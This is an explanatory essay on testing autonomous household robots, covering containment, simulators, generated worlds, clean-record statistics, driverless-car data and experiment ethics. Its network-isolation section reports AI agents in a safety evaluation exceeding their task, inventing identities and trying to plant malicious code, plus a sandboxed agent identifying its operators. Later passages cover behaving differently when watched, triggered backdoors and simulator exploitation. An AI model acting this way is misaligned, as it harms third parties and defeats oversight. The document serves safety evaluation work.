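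Thea's main check is a safety filter for the robot's base. Just before the robot moves, the filter measures the free distance in front, behind and on both sides, and shortens or blocks the movement if necessary. The language model cannot skip or override this step. Wang and colleagues call the system an initial attempt and list force limits, safety around people and use outside the laboratory as open problems.

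Taken literally, their claim is too strong, because factories contain physical actions every day. An industrial robot typically works in a fenced cell with an interlocked gate that stops the robot when opened. In the Association for Advancing Automation's *Robot Safety, Everything But Routine*, the standards director of a robot industry association describes serious injuries during production as very unlikely. He has an interest in saying so, but there is a good physical reason to believe him. An arm that is bolted to the floor and can reach 1.5 metres cannot touch anyone behind a fence 2 metres away, whichever action its software selects. The fence also has to stop anything the arm might throw.

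This argument doesn't depend on the robot following a fixed program, so it also applies to spontaneous action. The argument is weaker for a robot that can walk up to the fence and push it. A robot rewarded for learning might practise on the gate latch, so the latch has to be out of its reach.

The factory record is less reassuring when people go inside the enclosure. According to the US workplace safety agency OSHA, studies in Sweden and Japan indicate that many robot accidents happen during programming, testing, setup, adjustment or repair rather than normal operation. A factory cell is in production most of the time, but a test enclosure is always in the riskier condition because it is used for testing and somebody has to go in to pick up the broken glass and put the toys back.

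A barrier can add to the danger for a person inside it. OSHA lists a case in which a worker entered a robot's working range to do maintenance, and the robot pinned him against a steel safety pole. If a person could go through a gate and reach a machine before it has stopped, the Machinery Regulation requires a lock that keeps the gate closed until the danger is over. For a humanoid, that should mean keeping the gate locked until the robot is lying on the floor or hanging from a hoist, because a standing robot can still fall.

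Wang and colleagues are right that a fence cannot undo what a robot has done. After a failed software test, an engineer can restore the whole computer from a saved copy, but no one can restore a broken vase that way. In an enclosure, researchers can make up for this by using only things they can replace, such as cheap glasses. In a home, the best substitute is to restrict the robot to reversible actions. In Nowaczyk's example, an AI agent that looks after electric vehicles first tries out a plan in simulation. It may then send only reversible commands within set limits, such as temporarily reducing a vehicle's power.

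Reversible actions are harder to list in a home. Taking a pan off the stove, for example, can be reversed only for a few minutes before the dinner spoils. The claim about sandboxes is therefore most convincing for homes, where no barrier separates the robot from the owner and her belongings.

### How a network link gets around a fence

A fence confines a robot's body but not its software. Even if the robot is weak, a model with an internet connection might operate a second robot in another building, open a smart lock, or send a technician a plausible message asking him to open the gate. Singh and colleagues point out that a two-way link installed to observe a machine can also carry an attacker's commands to it.

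A test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) in July 2026 showed how this can happen, although no robot was involved. AISI gave AI agents a cybersecurity challenge on a simulated network and deliberately left their internet access on (*Incident Report*, 2026). In 10 of 122 runs, an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a real, publicly used software project and invented identities to win approval for it. A human maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no resulting real-world harm.

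The agents used a connection that the testers had opened for downloading tools, so they did not break out of their sandbox. Nobody had asked for the fake identities, so these were spontaneous actions within a requested task. The institute's general security monitoring detected the activity only after it had begun, because nobody had built a live monitor for the test. AISI now requires evaluators to justify internet access and is adding live monitoring. It also concludes that good containment should not depend on the model respecting its boundaries.

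A robot enclosure with open internet access would have the same gap, and general-purpose language models like the agents in that test can now control robots. The surest remedy is to run the model on the robot and give the enclosure no outside connection. Researchers can then save the records to a local disk and install updates by hand.

If the model is too large to run on the robot, the enclosure needs a link to a data centre. The researchers should limit the link to a single server and restrict that server's other connections just as strictly, because the model runs there, outside the fence. They also have to plan for the link failing. A simple method is to have the server send a regular signal and the robot make a controlled stop when it no longer receives the signal.

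Isolation weakens the evidence a test can provide. A household robot will probably be online to order groceries or message its owner, and a test without a connection cannot show how it would use one. Researchers can instead offer it imitation services, such as a shop that accepts orders and delivers nothing, but the model may detect the pretence. In another test, which AISI reported in April 2026, a sandboxed agent identified the institute by name and worked out the identity of one of its human operators, despite countermeasures. An imitation shop is also a simulation, so it has its own sim-to-real gap.

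## What simulators leave out

An imitation shop simulates one service inside a real kitchen. Researchers can also simulate the kitchen, the robot and the people. If they cut the network connection, such a test satisfies the containment claim almost completely. It is weaker on the evidence claim because simulations differ from the real world (the sim-to-real gap).

### How a simulated trial runs

Before a trial, engineers enter the robot's shape, joints and motors into the simulator, along with each object's shape, mass and friction. During the trial, the simulator draws the picture that the robot's camera would record, and the controller, the trained model that selects the robot's movements, returns a command. The simulator calculates the resulting forces, advances the scene by a tiny time step and draws the next picture. This loop repeats until the trial ends, when a program checks whether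 the robot completed the task.

Simulated trials take much less time and human work than real ones. *GigaWorld-1* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites a case in which 2,500 real trials took 100 hours of human work. *Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation* (Li, Hsu and colleagues, 2024) introduced SIMPLER, a set of simulated test scenes. One consumer graphics card computes 3,500 of its two-millisecond steps per second, so a trial runs seven times as fast as in reality. A simulator can also start every trial from exactly the same position, which a person putting a can back on a table cannot do.

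### Friction, sensors, clocks and people

The survey *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues, 2025) traces the sim-to-real gap to many separate simplifications. Some of the most important concern contact between objects. Real materials deform under pressure, and two surfaces can stick, slip and separate within a moment. Most simulators save computing time by treating objects as perfectly rigid and using simple rules for friction.

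A small error in friction can decide a whole trial. A gripper with two fingers can hold an object if

2 × μ × F ≥ m × g

where μ is the friction coefficient, F is the force with which each finger squeezes, and m × g is the object's weight. Suppose the small home robot squeezes a 300-gram glass, which weighs 2.9 N, with 4 N per finger. If the simulator sets μ to 0.5, the grip can hold 4 N and every lift succeeds. If the real glass is soapy and μ is 0.3, the grip can hold only 2.4 N and the robot drops the glass every time. With a 200-gram glass, the same error would make no difference.

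Simulators often idealise the robot too. *Closing the Reality Gap* (2026), a study of robot hands, points out that simulators frequently give the controller the exact position of an object and the exact angle of every joint, which a real robot has to estimate from imperfect sensors. It also lists simplified motors as a source of error. Aljalbout and colleagues add that battery voltage drops under load, which leaves the motors weaker than the simulator predicts. Wear changes a robot over months, so a simulator tuned to a new robot gradually becomes less accurate.

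Simulators can miss timing faults because they can run every command on schedule, while a real computer delivers some late. Singh and colleagues describe a hypothetical controller that passes a large set of simulated tests and then makes unsafe contact on a real robot. The fault did not show up in simulation because the simulated gripper had ideal flexibility and the commands arrived at perfectly regular intervals.

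According to Aljalbout and colleagues, simulators usually represent people as simple agents with preset movements and basic reactions to the robot. If a simulated toddler always steps back when the robot approaches, the controller can learn to keep driving. The language model that played the owner in Patel and Chernova's simulated home was more lifelike but was still following instructions to save effort.

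Controllers can also score well by exploiting a simulator's mistakes, and curiosity could make this worse. Suppose an error in the contact calculation makes two wedged objects tremble. A robot rewarded for learning progress can earn that reward by learning to predict the trembling, so it may spend its time studying an effect that doesn't happen with real objects.

### Domain randomisation

Engineers often do not know the true friction of a glass. With domain randomisation, they need only a range that includes the true value to prepare a robot for the real world. They might vary the friction, mass, motor strength or lighting at random within such ranges for each simulated training run, and the controller learns whatever works best on average.

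Li and colleagues note that this has worked for walking robots and for robot hands that turn objects in their fingers. Aljalbout and colleagues report that training in simulation has also produced racing drones that beat human champions. A simulator can therefore be wrong in many details and still produce a controller that works.

But randomisation covers only what the engineers varied. Suppose they vary the friction coefficient μ between 0.2 and 0.8 for the 300-gram glass. At 0.2, each finger has to squeeze with about 7.4 N. Nothing in the simulator can buckle, so squeezing that hard every time has no drawback there, and the controller may then crush a thin plastic cup of juice. Varying the friction prepares the robot for soapy glasses but can make it worse with soft cups, because the engineers did not vary softness.

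The same limit applies to simulated people. Engineers can randomise a simulated child's height and walking speed, but the child will not sit on the robot unless somebody thought to include that behaviour. Engineers have even more to vary when the robot acts spontaneously.

### How SIMPLER compares simulation with reality

The SIMPLER researchers wanted a simulator good enough to identify the better of two controllers trained on real robots, not an exact copy of reality. They replayed recorded commands and adjusted the simulated arm until it moved like the real one. They also placed photographs of the real background behind the simulated objects and copied real surface textures onto the objects.

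To measure how well the simulator ranks controllers, they introduced the mean maximum rank violation. Let R_i be the real success rate of controller i. For any two controllers,

rank violation = |R_i − R_j| if the simulator puts them in the wrong order, and 0 otherwise

Each controller's score is its largest rank violation with any other controller, and the final measure is the average of these scores. It runs from 0 to 1, and lower is better. Here is a made-up example with three controllers:

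| Controller | Success in reality | Success in simulation | Largest rank violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 50% | 0.2 |
| B | 60% | 70% | 0.2 |
| C | 30% | 20% | 0 |

The simulator swaps A and B, whose real success rates differ by 0.2, and ranks C correctly. The measure is (0.2 + 0.2 + 0)/3, or about 0.13. If A had succeeded 62% of the time in reality, the same swap would give only 0.013, because choosing the wrong controller would hardly matter.

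SIMPLER had an average rank violation of 0.056 on tasks with a Google robot, such as picking up a can and opening a drawer. The correlation between real and simulated success rates, r, was 0.924, where 1 means that the results lie on a rising straight line and 0 means no linear relationship. When the researchers randomised the scenes' appearance instead of matching it to photographs, the rank violation rose to 0.143, slightly worse than in the example. Randomisation can help when training a controller, but in these tests it made the simulator less reliable for evaluating controllers.

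SIMPLER also predicted that a controller called Octo-Base would be unusually sensitive to the colour and texture of the robot's own arm. The researchers confirmed this by wrapping a real arm in gift paper, which hurt Octo-Base's performance more than that of another controller trained on the same data. But SIMPLER mostly covers rigid objects, so it is weak evidence about handling laundry or soup.

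### Safety rates are harder to predict than rankings

A simulator can rank controllers perfectly and still get their success rates badly wrong. If it gave the three controllers success rates of 8%, 6% and 3%, a tenth of the real rates, the rank violation would be 0 and the correlation 1. An engineer could still pick the best controller, but a family that wants to know how often a robot will break something needs the actual rate.

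*MANIGUARD* (Peng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated and real runs of three controllers on two kinds of household task, one of which was opening a drawer with an object in the way. Varying the conditions gave twelve combinations, each with 30 simulated and 30 real runs. Simulated and real results agreed closely on how often the robot completed the task (r = 0.91) and how often it did so safely (r = 0.88), but hardly at all on how often it broke a safety rule (r = 0.09). The success rate can't be used in place of the rule-breaking rate, because in the wider simulated tests each trained controller also broke a safety rule in between 6% and 21% of its successful runs.

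Some of the disagreement between the simulated and real results may come from the experiment itself. If the true violation rate is 20%, the rate measured over 30 runs typically varies by about seven percentage points through chance. The real scenes matched the simulated ones only approximately, and a human judged the real runs while a program judged the simulated ones. A better-matched simulator might agree more closely with the real runs.

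The same kinds of accident happened in simulation and on the real robot. In both, for example, one controller knocked over the object before opening the drawer. Developers can therefore use a simulator to look for things that can go wrong, but not to estimate how often accidents will happen in a home.

### Worlds generated by a trained model

Building a simulated kitchen by hand takes a long time, and cloth, liquids and people are especially hard to simulate. A newer method uses a video model trained on recordings to predict how scenes change. Given a picture and the robot's next movements, the model generates the pictures that should follow. The controller responds to these, and the cycle repeats as in an ordinary simulator. Developers don't have to enter values such as the friction of a towel, but they can't look up those values in the model either.

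Simulators make it easy to test dangerous scenes. Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics Team (2025), in *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator*, used an image editor to add hazards to photographs of a robot's table. The simulated robot touched a person's hand as it reached for a block after being told "Quick, grab the red block!" When told to close a laptop, it shut the lid on a pair of scissors. The team rebuilt both scenes with props, and the real robot behaved in the same unsafe way.

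The team also checked its generated worlds against more than 1,600 real trials. The generated worlds were good at ranking eight versions of the team's controller by performance, but they underestimated success rates. Each episode lasted only eight seconds, and in one, an object appeared from nowhere while the gripper was handling something else.

In evaluations from 2026, agreement between generated worlds and real trials ranged from excellent to poor. *RoboWorld* (Jeon and Ye, 2026) reports a correlation of 0.989. *ProWorld* (Wang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) reports 0.95 for its own generated world but only 0.67 and 0.33 for two others, all on the same twelve pairs of controller and task. In *Physical Canvas* (2026), the average correlation rose from 0.602 to 0.885 when the researchers trained the video model on physical state as well as pictures. *Video World Models Need Predictable Latents*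 (2026) describes generated worlds that ranked two controllers in the wrong order when the researchers shortened the calculation to save time. A developer therefore has to check each generated world against real trials before relying on it.

A high correlation can still conceal inflated success rates. The ProWorld researchers fitted a line to their results:

generated success = 0.82 × real success + 10.5 percentage points

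By this line, a controller that succeeds 10% of the time in reality would succeed about 19% of the time in simulation. Before the researchers added examples of failure to the training data, the simulated figure would have been 26%, even though the correlation was already 0.93. The DeepMind team's simulated worlds understated success instead, so no standard correction would work for both.

### Convincing pictures, wrong physics

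The inflated success rates come partly from the video model turning missed grasps into successful lifts. Robot recordings mostly show people demonstrating a task correctly, so the model's training data contains many cups rising with a gripper and few staying on the table. When the gripper closes on empty air, the model may still generate a rising cup.

*DreamTrue* (Li, Li et al., 2026) measured how common such errors are. The researchers altered recorded robot movements so that some grasps would probably miss, and three people inspected the 160 resulting videos. At first, 48% showed an implausible interaction between the robot and an object. After the researchers trained the model further with a reward for avoiding defects that people had marked in other videos, the share fell to 6%. Standard scores for picture quality barely changed, so they would not have revealed the problem or the improvement.

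Picture quality is still a useful measure. Ma and colleagues compared many automatic scores with human judgements of whether a generated run ended like the real one and looked right. Measures of visual fidelity had an average correlation of 0.78 with those judgements. Scores for a stable background correlated negatively (−0.45), because a video in which nothing moves gets a high score even though it follows none of the commands. An AI judge's ratings of physical interaction also failed to track human judgements (−0.11), but a judge that the researchers trained on human verdicts about outcomes gave the same score as people 88% of the time.

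Errors also build up, because each generated clip becomes the starting point for the next. Ma and colleagues found that the output of several video models was convincing at first, but within 40 seconds objects changed identity or the viewpoint drifted. These tests are far too short to cover a household robot that acts spontaneously, which might wait an hour, move one mug and cause a problem the next morning.

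*Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) warns that a simulator tuned on familiar controllers may misjudge a controller that reaches new situations or exploits a flaw in the generated video. A robot that explores on its own is likely to do both. The good correlations come from controllers carrying out assigned tasks, and they may not hold for a robot that chooses what to do, such as looking behind the fridge.

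### What a laboratory misses about people

Testing a real robot with real volunteers avoids the problem of simulated physics, but a laboratory still leaves out much of ordinary life. For *Studying Drink-Serving Service Robots in the Real World*, Langedijk, Odabasi and colleagues took two robots to care homes in Denmark and Germany, a university canteen and the lobby of a concert hall. In the canteen and lobby, they recorded about 200 encounters in which a robot offered people water.

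The researchers had judged the robots' synthetic voices very natural, but many older residents could not understand them, and researchers often had to repeat every sentence. In the lobby, the voice was too quiet once a crowd had gathered. When one robot guided a resident, its loudspeakers faced forwards while the resident walked behind it.

People also did things the researchers had not planned for. Some put empty glasses back on the robot's tray, so it was not always clear which glasses were clean. A group of children tried to press the emergency stop button, and a researcher had to intervene. At the German care home, the researchers had prepared only for the people on the test floors, but residents from other floors and visiting relatives also turned up.

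Langedijk and colleagues conclude that laboratory studies do not sufficiently prepare researchers for tests in real settings. Their evidence is qualitative, and they did not run matched laboratory trials to compare how many problems each setting revealed. In two of the three experiments, people operated the robots by remote control, so the study shows more about people and places than about how an autonomous robot behaves. Some of the problems were also avoidable. For example, inviting a few older people to the laboratory would probably have revealed the problem with the robot's voice.

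The used glasses are harder to anticipate. An engineer can add them to a simulator in an afternoon, but has no reason to until somebody has seen a guest put one back. Field trials therefore improve simulators as well as checking them.

### Safer tests show less

Each setting protects people by leaving something out:

| Setting | What it mainly leaves out | Who could get hurt |
|---|---|---|
| Physics simulator | Exact contact, wear, most human behaviour | Nobody |
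| Generated world | Reliable physics, long stretches of time | Nobody |
| Enclosure with props | People, and hazards such as hot oil | Staff who go inside |
| Laboratory with volunteers | Crowds, children, household habits | Volunteers and staff |
| Home or lobby in use | Events too rare to occur during the trial | Anyone present |

A test becomes safer but less informative as its setting leaves more out. A generated world reduces this trade-off a little because it can put a simulated hand in the gripper's way, where no responsible researcher would put a real hand. But the generated video cannot establish how hard the real gripper would press.

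How much an omission matters depends on the robot's job. If a robot only fetches mugs on request, a test without people can still show whether it grips them properly and avoids the furniture. If it tidies spontaneously, the test also needs to include the owner, because whether the robot was right to move a mug at all depends on what the owner wanted.

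## How much a clean test record proves

Suppose the small home robot tidies a test kitchen for 1,000 hours, with a volunteer playing the owner, and harms nobody. The containment claim held for the whole test. The evidence claim is harder to support, because 1,000 hours is a short time to look for rare accidents, even in a perfect copy of a real kitchen.

### The 3/n rule

Let r be the true rate of harm per hour. If harms occur at random and at a constant rate, the probability of seeing none in n hours is

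P(no harm) = e^(−r × n)

A high rate would make a clean record unlikely. To find the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with the record, statisticians usually set this probability to 5% and solve for r:

e^(−r × n) = 0.05, so r = 2.996/n, or about 3/n

After 1,000 clean hours, the upper limit on the rate of harm is 3 harms per 1,000 hours, or about one every 333 hours. At that rate, 1,000 robots working ten hours a day would cause 30 harms a day.

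This is only an upper limit, so the robot may be far safer. But a robot that does harm once in 1,000 hours would have a 37% chance of passing the test without an incident, so a clean record does little to distinguish it from one that never does harm. The testers would need about 11 million clean hours to lower the limit for the whole fleet to one harm a year, which would take a single robot running day and night about 1,250 years.

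A 95% upper limit means that if the true rate were above the limit, a record this clean would turn up less than 5% of the time. The chance that this particular robot is below the limit also depends on how common dangerous robots were to begin with, so it need not be 95%.

A single harm in the 1,000 hours raises the limit from 3/n to about 4.7/n, or one harm every 211 hours. The developers may prefer to repair the fault and restart the count, which is reasonable if the repair worked and they report every attempt. If the repairs don't work, a robot that does harm once every 333 hours on average still has a 64% chance of at least one clean 1,000-hour run in 20 attempts.

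### Why spontaneous action breaks the rule

The rule assumes that the risk is the same in every hour, that the hours are independent, that the testers notice every harm and that the test resembles later use. These assumptions are roughly true of a machine that makes the same weld all day, but not of a robot that acts spontaneously.

One reason is that the robot picks its own situations. If it went near the stove only 20 times in 1,000 hours, the testers have only 20 trials of its behaviour there, however long it spent folding towels. Even if all 20 visits were harmless, the robot could still cause harm on about one visit in seven. A family that cooks more than the volunteer did could give it many more reasons to go near the stove.

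The hours differ even more if the robot is rewarded for learning progress. Once it can predict everything in the test kitchen, it stops earning the reward and may do very little for the last 500 hours, but those hours still count towards n. In a new home almost everything is unfamiliar, so the robot starts exploring again, and the later test hours are poor evidence of how it will behave in its first week there.

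Learning also changes the system. The software in Patel and Chernova's simulated home retrained every five days. At ten hours a day, each version would have only 50 hours of testing, which gives an upper limit of one harm every 17 hours. That limit is too pessimistic, because a retrained model usually has a lot in common with the previous one, but the rule doesn't count hours from earlier versions. Updates from the manufacturer raise the same problem. A developer could freeze the software after the test, but then the robot couldn't learn where its owner keeps her bowls.

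Then there are situations that the test never included. If u is the share of a robot's working hours that it spends in such situations,

overall rate = (1 − u) × rate in tested situations + u × rate in untested situations

Suppose the robot never does harm in the situations it was tested in. If 1% of its hours at home involve something new, such as a visitor's dog, and it does harm once in every ten of those hours, the overall rate is one harm per 1,000 hours. A fleet operating for a total of 10,000 hours a day would cause ten harms a day. More testing in the same kitchen would not reveal this, because the tests would still leave out the new situations. Singh and colleagues give a similar example from driving, where a test can include every kind of weather and still omit a hidden pedestrian combined with late braking.

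The test itself may also affect behaviour. Some recent AI models say they suspect they are being tested. Sinha and colleagues warn that a robot could behave differently around human observers, or change its surroundings to reduce oversight, though they report no case of a robot doing either. This could happen without a deliberate plan, because training may have rewarded careful behaviour more often when people were watching. An enclosure with a fence, several cameras and someone by a stop button is easy to recognise as a test. Researchers can compare hours with and without a visible observer, but this tests only the cues they thought to remove.

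### The weakest-link rule

Counting hours gives no indication of which kinds of evidence are missing. Singh and colleagues propose a rule for this. They describe 15 dimensions of evidence, such as how accurately a test reproduces timing and whether another team could repeat it, and grade each one absent, weak, moderate or strong. For a given safety claim, a reviewer picks out the dimensions whose failure would be enough to invalidate it. Then

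highest permissible grade for the claim = lowest grade among those dimensions

If the available information is too thin to grade a dimension, it counts as absent.

One worked example is a robot arm controlled by a vision-language-action model. The model succeeds at many simulated tasks, and a second set of tests uses SIMPLER's method to compare simulated results with real ones. The developer wants to conclude that the arm can safely work beside people.

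| Evidence | Grade | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Records of what happened | Strong | The simulator saves its full state |
| Control over test conditions | Strong | Engineers can script each variation |
| Ability to run enough tests | Strong | Many simulations run in parallel |
| Transfer of ordinary tasks to a real arm | Moderate | Paired tests compare the ranking of models |
| Contact forces and the arm's response | Weak | Nobody has checked them on the real arm |
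| Timing | Weak | Nobody has measured delays under a realistic load |
| Attacks and faults | Weak | The tests omit false depth readings and objects that trigger hidden behaviour |

The last row refers partly to backdoors. An attacker can train a model to behave normally until a particular object comes into view, so it would pass every test that didn't include that object.

The claim that the arm is safe beside people therefore gets a weak grade. Another million simulated tasks would not raise it, since they would add to a dimension that is already strong. The developer has to improve all three weak dimensions before the grade can rise. For now, the results support a narrower claim about how models compare on ordinary tasks under the tested conditions.

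A developer can also narrow the claim. Suppose a separate hardware limiter stops the arm whenever it presses too hard. The claim that the arm never exceeds the force limit then depends on the limiter's sensors, speed and stopping power. The developer no longer needs evidence about the model's perception, provided the limiter doesn't rely on the same cameras. The limiter still needs its own tests, and the narrower claim is only about contact force, so it doesn't cover the toy on the stove.

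The rule does not provide a probability of harm. Two robots graded weak could differ a thousandfold in how often they hurt someone, and a robot with three weak dimensions gets the same grade as a robot with one. Strong grades on every dimension do not prove that a robot is safe, because parts that work separately can fail in combination. Both the grades and the choice of dimensions are judgements, although Singh and colleagues say that a reviewer may not drop a dimension because its grade is inconvenient. The rule is best used to reject conclusions that go too far and to decide what to measure next.

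### What driverless cars have shown

Driverless cars have the largest and most closely studied safety record of any robots. In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the US research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock asked how far such cars would have to drive to demonstrate their safety. The US road death rate was then 1.09 per 100 million miles. By the 3/n rule, a fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its rate was no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

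Estimating the death rate to within 20% would take much longer, because the margin of error depends on the number of deaths observed:

deaths needed = (1.96/0.2)² ≈ 96

If the cars were as dangerous as human drivers, they would have to drive 8.8 billion miles to reach 96 deaths, which would take the same fleet about 400 years. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test drives alone could not show that the cars were safe before they were released. At the time, Google's cars had driven about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode.

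That project became Waymo, a driverless taxi company whose cars had covered 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. Waymo compares its cars' crashes with the number expected from human drivers over the same distance in the same areas. The counts below are rounded.

| Type of crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | −95% |
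| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 440 | 80 | −82% |
| Any reported injury | 1,020 | 180 | −82% |
| Injured pedestrian | 93 | 7 | −93% |

The serious-injury figure is based on about three crashes, so by chance alone the true reduction could be anywhere from roughly 85% to 99%. Waymo says it has not driven enough miles for a meaningful comparison of deaths. Its total is just short of RAND's 275 million miles, but that number applied only to a fleet with no deaths.

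The comparison excludes motorways, and the cities have no appreciable snowfall. Quartz (2026) reports that the cars drive only on roads mapped in advance. The total mileage also combines many software versions, so the current version has driven far fewer miles. Waymo argues that splitting the data by version would leave too few crashes to analyse, and it assesses each new version separately before release.

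*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), an independent study for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), supports the main finding. It covers about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. Companies have to report scrapes that most drivers would never mention to the police, so the researchers read the crash descriptions and counted only the crashes that a reasonable person would have reported. Waymo had 1.28 such crashes per million miles, 68% fewer than the 4.06 for human drivers.

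The size of the benefit depends a good deal on the comparison. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) gives a reduction of only 35% for San Francisco, while Waymo reports 90% fewer injury crashes there. The two figures cover different crashes and periods, but part of the gap probably comes from the human benchmark. Waymo gives more weight to the parts of the city where its cars drive most and adds an allowance for unreported injuries. Teoh and colleagues used the whole urban area, including Oakland, and made no such allowance. In Austin, IIHS found that Waymo's crash rate was 4% higher than that of human drivers, though the sample was small.

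Empty cars also affect the injury figures. Nearly half of the Waymo cars in the crashes that Teoh and colleagues counted had nobody inside, so there were fewer people to injure. Waymo replies that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is in the car, and crashes in which airbags deployed also fell by 82%. This is a good reply, but it doesn't show how much of the drop in injuries comes from empty seats.

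A sharper dispute is over which human drivers to compare the cars with. Andrew Miller, who writes the newsletter *Changing Lanes*, quotes a finding by the group Impact NYC that Waymo's cars have fewer injury crashes than New York's for-hire fleet, but a significantly higher rate of crashes with a serious injury or death. Miller says the finding is wrong. Professional drivers are a fair benchmark for a taxi service, and they may well be safer than the average driver. But Waymo says that no public data on taxi and ride-hailing drivers cover a wide range of crash types. Its cars have also had so few serious crashes that one or two more would noticeably change the result.

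The insurers' association NAMIC is asking for credible data on the frequency, severity, cause and repair cost of losses before its members set different rates for automated miles, according to *IIHS Says Waymo Data Point to Lower Crash Rates in Limited Deployments* (Washington, 2026). Waymo cites a study with the reinsurer Swiss Re that found 92% fewer injury claims, but that study covered 25 million miles, less than a tenth of the current total.

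On balance, the evidence is strong that Waymo's cars crash less often than human drivers do on the streets where they operate. There is no such evidence for other companies, because only Waymo publishes its driverless mileage, and outsiders cannot calculate a crash rate without that figure. Teoh and colleagues note that an Uber test vehicle killed a pedestrian in 2018 and that a car from Cruise, another driverless taxi company, later dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into its path. Both programmes shut down. The researchers also caution that a car is not necessarily safe just because it crashes less often than human drivers, some of whom are drunk or distracted.

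### Building the evidence after release

Waymo collected nearly all of this evidence by releasing its cars. A defender of early release can therefore argue that no closed test can supply the proof demanded beforehand, so the developer should release a few robots, monitor them closely and expand only while the record stays good. This argument is strong because released robots meet the dogs and visitors that the test left out. They also gather experience quickly. Waymo reported in an earlier update that its fleet was driving more than 4 million miles a week. At that rate, it takes less than three days to cover the 1.3 million miles that Google's cars drove between 2009 and 2015.

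Waiting can also do harm. In GHSA's *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often*, the head of the Governors Highway Safety Association complains that people expect driverless cars to be flawless but accept the deaths that human drivers cause. Waymo cites RAND modelling in which releasing driverless cars only slightly safer than human drivers prevented more harm than waiting years for much safer ones. That reasoning works for cars because human driving kills tens of thousands of Americans a year. It is much weaker for a robot that tidies unasked, because an untidy home is rarely dangerous.

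The 3/n rule gives a rough guide to how fast a release can grow. After n clean hours, if the true rate of harm is at the rule's limit, a further m hours would cause 3 × m/n harms on average. A stage that adds as many hours as all the earlier ones together could therefore cause up to three harms on average, however large the fleet is, and a stage ten times as long as that could cause up to 30. A developer who starts from 1,000 hours and doubles the total at each stage needs 14 clean stages to pass the 11 million hours calculated above. After a major update, the release should go back to an earlier stage.

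This method is easiest to justify when the harms are small. Estimating how often a robot breaks mugs to within 20% takes about 96 broken mugs, which a company can replace, but the same precision for serious burns takes about 96 burned people. For severe harms, developers therefore need to count warning signs, such as a hot pan left near the edge of the worktop, and act before anyone is hurt. Those counts help only if the warning signs predict the injuries.

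People who live or travel near the robots bear much of the risk, whether or not they have agreed to it, so the question is ethical as well as statistical. Teoh and colleagues mention a federal investigation into a Waymo car that struck a nine-year-old in a school zone and caused minor injuries. Monitoring also affects people who are never hurt, since it exposes data for as long as it continues, as Singh and colleagues note. For a home robot, that could mean years of video from inside the house.

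Monitoring is also difficult, even though US companies have to report driverless crashes to the federal government. Teoh and colleagues had to reduce 1,692 records to 977 separate incidents and then read the descriptions by hand, and some descriptions were completely blacked out. They call this method unsustainable as fleets grow.

A home robot would be even harder to monitor than a driverless car. A passenger tells the car where to go, the company can count its miles, and a crash usually leaves a dent. A robot that acts spontaneously has no obvious equivalent of a mile, since an hour beside the stove carries different risks from an hour in the hallway. There is also no human benchmark for the rate of unwanted actions, such as stacking papers that the owner had left in order. The owner may not report such actions, so the manufacturer would have to ask her regularly which of the robot's actions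 she had not wanted.

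## When an experiment with an autonomous robot is justified

A manufacturer that regularly asks a family which of its robot's actions they did not want is experimenting on them, even if it does not call this an experiment. The family supplies the evidence and bears part of the risk. Medical researchers must meet a long list of conditions before they may experiment on patients, and philosophers of technology have drawn up a similar list for experiments with machines.

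### Testing without a theory

*Explorative Experiments* (Schiaffonati, 2022) describes a team of robots that searches a building for victims after a gas leak. Engineers can build slow robots that communicate over long distances or faster ones with a shorter range. No theory predicts how either version will behave in a damaged building, so the engineers have to send the robots in to find out which does better.

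She calls this severe uncertainty, which means that people cannot give reliable odds for what will happen. A dice player knows the probability of each number. But an engineer who designed a robot only for obstacles with straight edges cannot reliably estimate how likely it is to fail when it meets a round one. The robot might misjudge the shape, plan a bad route or steer inaccurately along a good one.

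Schiaffonati calls such a trial an explorative experiment. In an ordinary laboratory experiment, a scientist decides in advance which factors to vary and holds the others constant. In an explorative experiment, the engineers have only partial control, which they gain late, by watching what the robot does in its surroundings and then changing the design. The *Editors' Overview* of a 2016 collection of papers on the subject summarises her distinction as one between a priori control, which relies on anticipation, and a posteriori control, which people exercise after an artefact has entered society.

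The designer of the robot often also tests it, because few other people understand such a complex system well enough. Natural scientists try to keep the experimenter independent of what she studies to limit the effect of her prejudices, but a designer who tests her own robot lacks that independence. For example, if the robot stacks the papers on a sofa, she may record a success even though the owner would consider it a nuisance.

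Spontaneous action makes the judgement harder still. Schiaffonati points out that engineers can compare a rescue robot with the purpose they built it for, by counting the victims it missed, for example, whereas an electron cannot perform well or badly. A robot that picks its own goals has no fixed purpose, so its testers first have to decide what would count as good behaviour, and the people who live with it may disagree.

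### From medical ethics to sixteen conditions

Van de Poel (2015), in *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology*, starts from a dilemma that David Collingridge described in 1980. While a technology is new, people can change it easily but do not know what its effects will be. By the time they know, it may be too entrenched to change. For example, a company could easily remove the camera from a prototype home robot, but this would be much harder once a million families had arranged their kitchens and their parents' care around robots that need cameras.

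Van de Poel thinks it is worth trying to predict a technology's effects better, but he sees limits to this, because surprises will still happen and people's attention drifts to thrilling, unlikely scenarios. He prefers to introduce a technology in small steps, monitor the effects and correct the design, an approach he traces partly to the philosopher Karl Popper. Since this amounts to experimenting on society, he asks what the rules for experiments on people would require.

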